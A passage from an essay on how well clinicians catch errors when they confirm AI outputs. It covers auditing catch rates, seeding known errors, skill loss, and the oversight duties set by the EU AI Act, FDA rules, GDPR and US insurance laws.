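But even a well-trained reviewer needs time to check. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department for four weeks. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would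 open it fell by 28% with each hour on shift.

At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of opening the system at the start of a shift would have about a 36% chance after four hours and a 13% chance after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but later hours may also have been busier or involved decisions for which doctors wanted less help. The odds of doctors using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they had not rejected it altogether.

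Doctors could ignore SHAKED, so the study did not measure how well they checked its advice. When doctors must confirm each output, they can't ignore it when they are short of time, and the quickest way to clear the queue is to accept everything. If doctors check less as a shift goes on, just as they used SHAKED less, the only change in the hospital's records will be faster approvals.

### What an audit needs to record

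None of these remedies has worked reliably enough for a hospital to assume that it will work there. The hospital has to measure the catch rate before and after introducing one, and it cannot do this if its software overwrites the AI's draft with the final version.

A hospital should first save the AI's unedited output, the software version and any explanation the reviewer saw. It should also record the reviewer's judgement before seeing the output, their final judgement and the time between the two. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend similar details for reports of AI incidents, including the system's stated uncertainty, what the user did and what happened next. They also ask for the number of cases the system handled, which is needed to calculate how often incidents occur.

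Recording a first judgement in every case would take too long. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI-written notes, suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's. Comparing the two can reveal omissions that routine review misses. The framework also recommends extra checks on complicated visits, such as first consultations and conversations about a serious diagnosis, where omissions matter most.

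The reviewer's first judgement helps explain why an error got through. If the reviewer was right at first and then accepted a wrong output, the hospital should look at how the software presents its advice. If the reviewer was wrong both times, better evidence, more training or a different reviewer is more likely to help.

Next, experts who do not know what the reviewer decided should establish the right answer. They need to examine both the outputs the reviewer accepted and those the reviewer changed. Suppose a reviewer changes 50 of 1,000 outputs and accepts the rest. The experts examine all 50 changed outputs and a random tenth of the accepted ones.

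| | AI output was correct | AI output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changed it (all 50 examined) | 30 | 20 |
| Reviewer accepted it (95 of 950 examined) | 92 | 3 |

It would be easy to conclude that the reviewer caught 20 of 23 errors, or 87%. But each accepted output in the sample stands for ten, so the reviewer probably missed about 30 errors. The catch rate is therefore about 20 out of 50, or 40%. The wrongful override rate is 30 out of about 950, or 3%. (If the reviewer changes a wrong output to something else that is also wrong, the error counts as missed.)

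Published studies rarely give enough information to do this. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts. The rates ranged from 12% to 38% and are as ambiguous as the agreement rates in the Utah pilots.

An audit of ordinary work is also imprecise. In the example, the estimate of 30 missed errors is extrapolated from the three that the experts found in the sample. The true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 84, so the catch rate could be between 19% and 66%. For a more precise estimate, the hospital could examine many more accepted outputs or deliberately add errors.

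### Adding known errors safely

A seeded error is a known error that the hospital places among real cases, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. The hospital knows how many seeded errors the reviewer has seen, so it can measure the catch rate without searching thousands of outputs for missed errors.

A seeded error could reach a patient, so the safest design uses past cases, with identifying details removed, in a queue that has no connection to prescriptions or patients' records. However, reviewers will know that they are taking a test, so they will probably check more carefully than usual.

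Seeding errors in the live queue is more realistic but needs stricter safeguards. The seeded case should belong to an invented patient, and the software should stop any resulting order or message before it leaves the system. The software should also tell the reviewer about the error as soon as they decide. The hospital should first test this with a few staff and confirm that no order or message gets out. It should suspend seeding when the department is under unusual pressure, because every seeded case takes time away from real patients.

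Altering a real patient's output is much riskier, even if the software corrects it after the doctor signs, because the doctor may read a wrong dose in the draft and tell the patient or a nurse about it before signing.

The hospital should tell staff that it seeds errors, but not which cases contain them. If staff find out by accident, they may suspect that any strange result is a test. That could be dangerous when a real patient's potassium is so high that it looks invented.

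The errors used to test reviewers should resemble the AI's real ones. The best source is mistakes that earlier audits found, including some that reviewers missed. Invented errors are often too obvious. A hospital that uses only errors its reviewers caught will also overestimate the catch rate, because it has left out the difficult ones.

Seeding also makes errors more common. If 1% of real outputs are wrong and the hospital adds one seeded error for every 50 outputs, reviewers see errors about three times as often. Research on rare targets suggests that this will make them more willing to object. If so, a week of seeding would overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year. Seeding continuously, as airports do, avoids this problem because the extra watchfulness becomes part of normal work. The hospital should still count wrongful overrides, in case reviewers start rejecting more correct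 outputs.

### Reading the result

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Catching 120 of 200 would give the same rate with a narrower interval, about 53% to 67%. These intervals assume that the results for each error are independent. If only five doctors reviewed the 50 errors, the uncertainty is greater, because one careless or unusually careful doctor could shift the result.

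The hospital may not need a more precise estimate of the catch rate. Suppose the same reviewers override 1% of correct outputs, and a wrong override is as harmful as a missed error. Ignoring the time and money spent on checking, review reduces errors if the AI is wrong more than 2.1% of the time at a catch rate of 46%, or more than 1.4% of the time at 72%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces errors at both catch rates.

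But fifty errors are too few to judge most remedies. If reviewers caught 24 of 50 before the hospital added source links and 30 of 50 afterwards, the catch rate would have risen by 12 percentage points. The confidence interval would run from about −7 to 31, so the links could have slightly lowered the catch rate or raised it substantially.

Catch rates can also differ widely between kinds of error, as they did in the paediatric discharge trial, and the overall rate doesn't show this. The table breaks down the 50 seeded errors in an invented example.

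| Kind of seeded error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Facts with a changed meaning | 7 of 15 | 47% | 25% to 70% |
| Omissions | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15% to 58% |

The hospital chose how many errors of each kind to seed, so it has to reweight the overall catch rate to match the mix of errors the AI really makes. If those errors are 10% invented facts, 30% changed meanings and 60% omissions, the reviewers would catch about 43% of them, well below the 60% catch rate on the seeded errors.

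The hospital should also count catches separately by severity, because an overall catch rate can hide missed dangerous errors. Reviewers who catch 26 of 40 minor errors and 4 of 10 dangerous ones have an overall rate of 60%, but a rate of only 40% for dangerous errors. Ten dangerous errors are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but the hospital can examine what the reviewer saw in each of the six misses. It should decide beforehand what result would lead it to change the review or restrict the AI, because almost any figure can seem acceptable once a department depends on the system.

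### Why one audit is not enough

An audit describes one version of the software, used by particular reviewers on particular patients, and all of these change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices approved in the US, which found that 44.9% had received software updates. An update may replace the errors that reviewers had learned to spot with different ones.

The AI's performance can also drift without an update, when the patient population changes or staff start recording information differently. Seeding errors does not reveal this drift, because it only measures how well the reviewer catches errors. If the catch rate stays at 60% but the AI's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, missed errors double from 8 to 16 per 1,000 outputs. The hospital therefore also has to keep checking a sample of real outputs.

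Confirmed diagnoses may arrive too late for a hospital to catch a drop in the AI's accuracy early. *Validation is not enough* notes that hospitals often take days or weeks to confirm which patients had sepsis. In the meantime, they can watch for missing data, and for changes in how often the system raises alerts or how quickly staff respond. Any of these can prompt someone to check the AI's accuracy, though none can show that it has fallen.

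Reviewers' behavior and skill can also change over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that doctors respond less to prompts from polyp-detection software as they work through a series of colonoscopies. Doctors who use AI for months may lose some of the skill they need to check it.

The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it.

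Critics objected that the study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The patients may have differed, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The result justifies looking for loss of skill, but it does not establish how much AI causes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin say the long-term effects on skill are poorly quantified and call for studies that test the same clinicians repeatedly.

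A hospital can check for skill loss on a small scale by asking reviewers each year to judge a set of past cases without AI. If their unaided accuracy and their catch rate both fall, they may be losing skill. If only the catch rate falls, the more likely causes are growing trust in the AI or a heavier workload. The sets should be equally difficult each year and contain only cases that are new to the reviewers.

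Few hospitals seem to have a lasting arrangement of this kind. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. These findings do not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight disappears once the software goes live, because some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not mention, and individual clinicians could still have been checking every output.

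Published guidance may be partly responsible. Evans (2026) reviewed frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support software and found none that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after release. Yet these professionals are the most likely to notice when a system starts making a new kind of mistake.

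## What do regulators require of the person who confirms?

Laws in the European Union and the United States describe what a person overseeing clinical AI must be able to do, such as understand an output and reject it. None of the laws discussed here sets a minimum share of AI errors that the person must catch, or explicitly requires anyone to measure how many they catch.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

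The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent body must assess the device before sale. Article 14 covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its text as of July 2026.

The article is mainly a rule for the company that supplies the system, which the Act calls the provider. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

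- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

Software that gives a nurse no way to reject a recommendation would probably break Article 14 of the EU AI Act. But the article does not generally require a person to confirm the system's decisions. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a system that acts by itself while a person monitors it could also comply.

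The clause on automation bias requires only awareness of the bias, which offers limited protection. Skitka's students and the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial still followed wrong advice. The clause on interpretation is similarly weak, because a heat map might help a provider comply even if it does not help doctors reject wrong outputs.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 does require human confirmation for remote biometric identification, which includes picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies this by citing the serious consequences of a wrong match.

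Under this rule, either person can block a match. Like the pairs of reviewers in the earlier example, the two people should catch more wrong matches but also reject more correct ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong match could get someone jailed.

EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the rule might not protect someone in Robert Williams's position. Article 26 bars police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a face search of recorded footage, but Williams's case also involved a photo line-up.

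### What Article 26 requires of a hospital

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may be dangerous, and report serious incidents immediately.

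The article does not define "support". A radiologist who has no time to open the scan arguably lacks support, but the Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum workload.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not come to light for two years. The logs also might not record the reviewer's first judgement, which is necessary for a useful audit.

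Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for most organisations the higher amount is the maximum. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

### When the duties reach medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. Hospitals therefore have more time to prepare.

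| AI system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage and remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need independent assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems of a model already on the market when the duties start | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

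The exemption for existing models also covers new copies of them. A private hospital could buy a scan reader in 2030 and have no duties under either article if the provider first sold that model before August 2028 and has not significantly changed its design. Publicly run hospitals may have to comply by 2030, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

The Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that the overlapping parts of the AI Act need not apply. It can limit Article 14 this way, but not Article 26.

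A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could stop both articles from applying to most medical devices. It would move devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply automatically. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, those requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act to that effect. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that several governments support limiting the Act's application to devices, though some want extra powers to set AI requirements in device law.

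Members of the European Parliament had proposed the same move during the 2026 negotiations. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that governments insisted on keeping devices under both laws. It hopes to change this through the revision of the device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

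Organisations that use AI already have a related duty, in force since February 2025, to address their staff's AI literacy. The European Union's 2026 regulation weakened this duty, so a hospital must now take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the quality of an explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

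1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the software.

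The heart-sound system fails the first condition, as do systems that read mammograms or chest X-rays, so they are all devices no matter how well they explain their output. The fourth condition matters for software that works from written records, such as a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests an antibiotic.

Under FDA guidance, developers should meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how its algorithm works and how they tested it. For each patient, the software should also point out missing or unusual data that could affect the recommendation. A developer that keeps its algorithm secret still has to give the clinician enough information to review the recommendation. Software for urgent decisions, such as an alarm for septic shock, generally remains a device because the clinician has no time for an independent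 review.

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The revision also relaxed the agency's approach to some risk scores.

In 2022, the FDA argued that a single answer is more likely than a list to cause automation bias. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a ranked list. Dropping the preference for lists may therefore do little harm. A greater concern is that more software can now reach clinicians without the FDA examining its accuracy, which leaves the clinician's review as one of the main safeguards.

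The fourth condition also concerns what the clinician can review, and a clinician might not do the review. Suppose a language model recommends an antibiotic and cites a guideline. A doctor who opens the guideline can check whether it supports the choice, even if the model reached its answer another way. A doctor short of time may just find the rationale convincing, as many participants did in the X-ray and skin-image experiments. The software would have the same legal status in both cases.

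### How a reviewer can weaken a patient's rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses oversight through patients' rights. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the patient can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Other articles entitle patients to meaningful information about the logic involved.

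If the heart-sound system labels a patient "normal" and sends them home without involving a doctor, the patient could probably invoke these rights. If a doctor accepts the label first, the decision may no longer be solely automated. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

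European data-protection authorities have said that human involvement in a decision counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that the same applies to an AI label that doctors almost always accept.

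A patient's claim to an explanation is strongest if the doctor barely checked the AI's decision, but the patient would have to find that out and prove it. A high rate of agreement between the doctor and the AI would not be enough proof.

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86, which can apply even if a person makes the final decision. But it covers only uses listed in Annex III. A patient whom an AI system ranked as low priority in an emergency department might be able to use it, while a woman whose mammogram an AI system misread generally could not. The same limit applies to the duty in Article 26 to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Both Ankolekar and Dennstädt and colleagues describe patients' rights under the Act as broader than these articles support.

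Article 22 may change too. The Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces that governments have agreed a position on the wider data-protection reform.

### Who answers for a mistake

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, adopted a policy on AI. Under the policy, physicians who choose to use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. They should be ready to justify following its advice and should document their reasons for departing from it. The policy does not bind individual boards or decide malpractice cases, but it shows how a board may judge a doctor who says that the AI was wrong.

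The policy assumes that the physician had a choice, but a doctor employed by a hospital may have no say in which software it buys, how many outputs they must confirm in an hour or whether they can see the underlying evidence. The hospital and the developer control those conditions, and courts can hold them liable too. New EU rules, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence.

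A doctor can face criticism for following wrong advice, for overriding correct advice, or eventually for not using AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) use the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when doctors can reasonably be expected to use a validated AI tool. They also argue that oversight requires competence and independence, not just the formal presence of a human.

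Fear of liability could make it harder for clinicians to judge AI output independently. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a mock-jury experiment in which people were more likely to find against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept doubtful flags, which would reduce overrides of correct flags but let more false alarms through.

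### Clinicians and insurance denials

Some American states require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, using independent medical judgement and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

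These laws focus human review on refusals, where a mistake can deprive a patient of treatment. Insurers can often let software approve claims without human review, because a wrong approval mainly costs money. This fits the cost-benefit condition described earlier.

A clinician's signature does not show that a review took place. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the insurer's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and said the process took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Arizona's wording would make reviews like these hard to defend, but a law that required only a clinician's approval might not.

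### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies from around the world. He argues that they expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, although the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe. A government agency can adopt a poor system, point to the human overseer as a safeguard and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

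Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Much of the clinical evidence, including the low rates at which reviewers caught errors in AI-drafted messages and lung pathology, supports his first objection. The medical boards' policy also illustrates his second objection if a board applies it to a doctor who had neither the time nor the information to catch the error.

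Defenders of oversight rules can reply that reviewers' performance depends on conditions the law can influence. Factory workers with heat maps, for example, caught nearly all wrong outputs. A provider can make outputs easier to check, a hospital can give reviewers enough time, and both can test whether reviewers catch errors. On this view, a poor catch rate is a reason to enforce the duty properly, and regulators have grounds to do so because Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system.

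That reply works only if someone has to produce the evidence.

| Rule | What an organisation has to show | What it could leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The design allows people to oversee the system effectively | How often overseers catch errors, unless "effectively" requires a test |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent people with training, authority and support oversee the system | Whether their workload lets them check |
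| FDA exemption | Clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation | Whether they do so, and whether it helps |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person had real influence on the decision, if the organisation says that it was not solely automated | Whether that person's decisions are any better than the AI's |
| State laws on insurance denials | A qualified clinician made the decision | How carefully the clinician reviewed the case |

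A hospital whose reviewers approved nearly everything could still produce training records, job descriptions and a screenshot of the "reject" button. So Green is right about what these rules usually demand. His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general, because the share of errors that reviewers catch varies so much between tasks. His proposed remedy does not depend on that claim. It would require each institution to show that its form of oversight works, which would rule out only the arrangements that fail that test.

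The AI Act could move in that direction without new legislation, through the technical standards and official guidelines that will explain what Article 14 means in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance testing does not easily handle requirements such as effective oversight. A checklist is cheap but may show little about performance, while an experiment with real reviewers costs more and its results may not apply to another hospital.

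The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording overrides and analysing patterns of disagreement. That would help, but it would miss the errors that reviewers accepted. A better requirement would be to test reviewers on cases with known AI errors before the system is sold, and to report together how often they catch errors and how often they override correct decisions. The provider is well placed to run this test because it can recruit reviewers from many hospitals and include enough errors of each kind. Each hospital would then have to show that its reviewers have at least as much time and information as those in the test.
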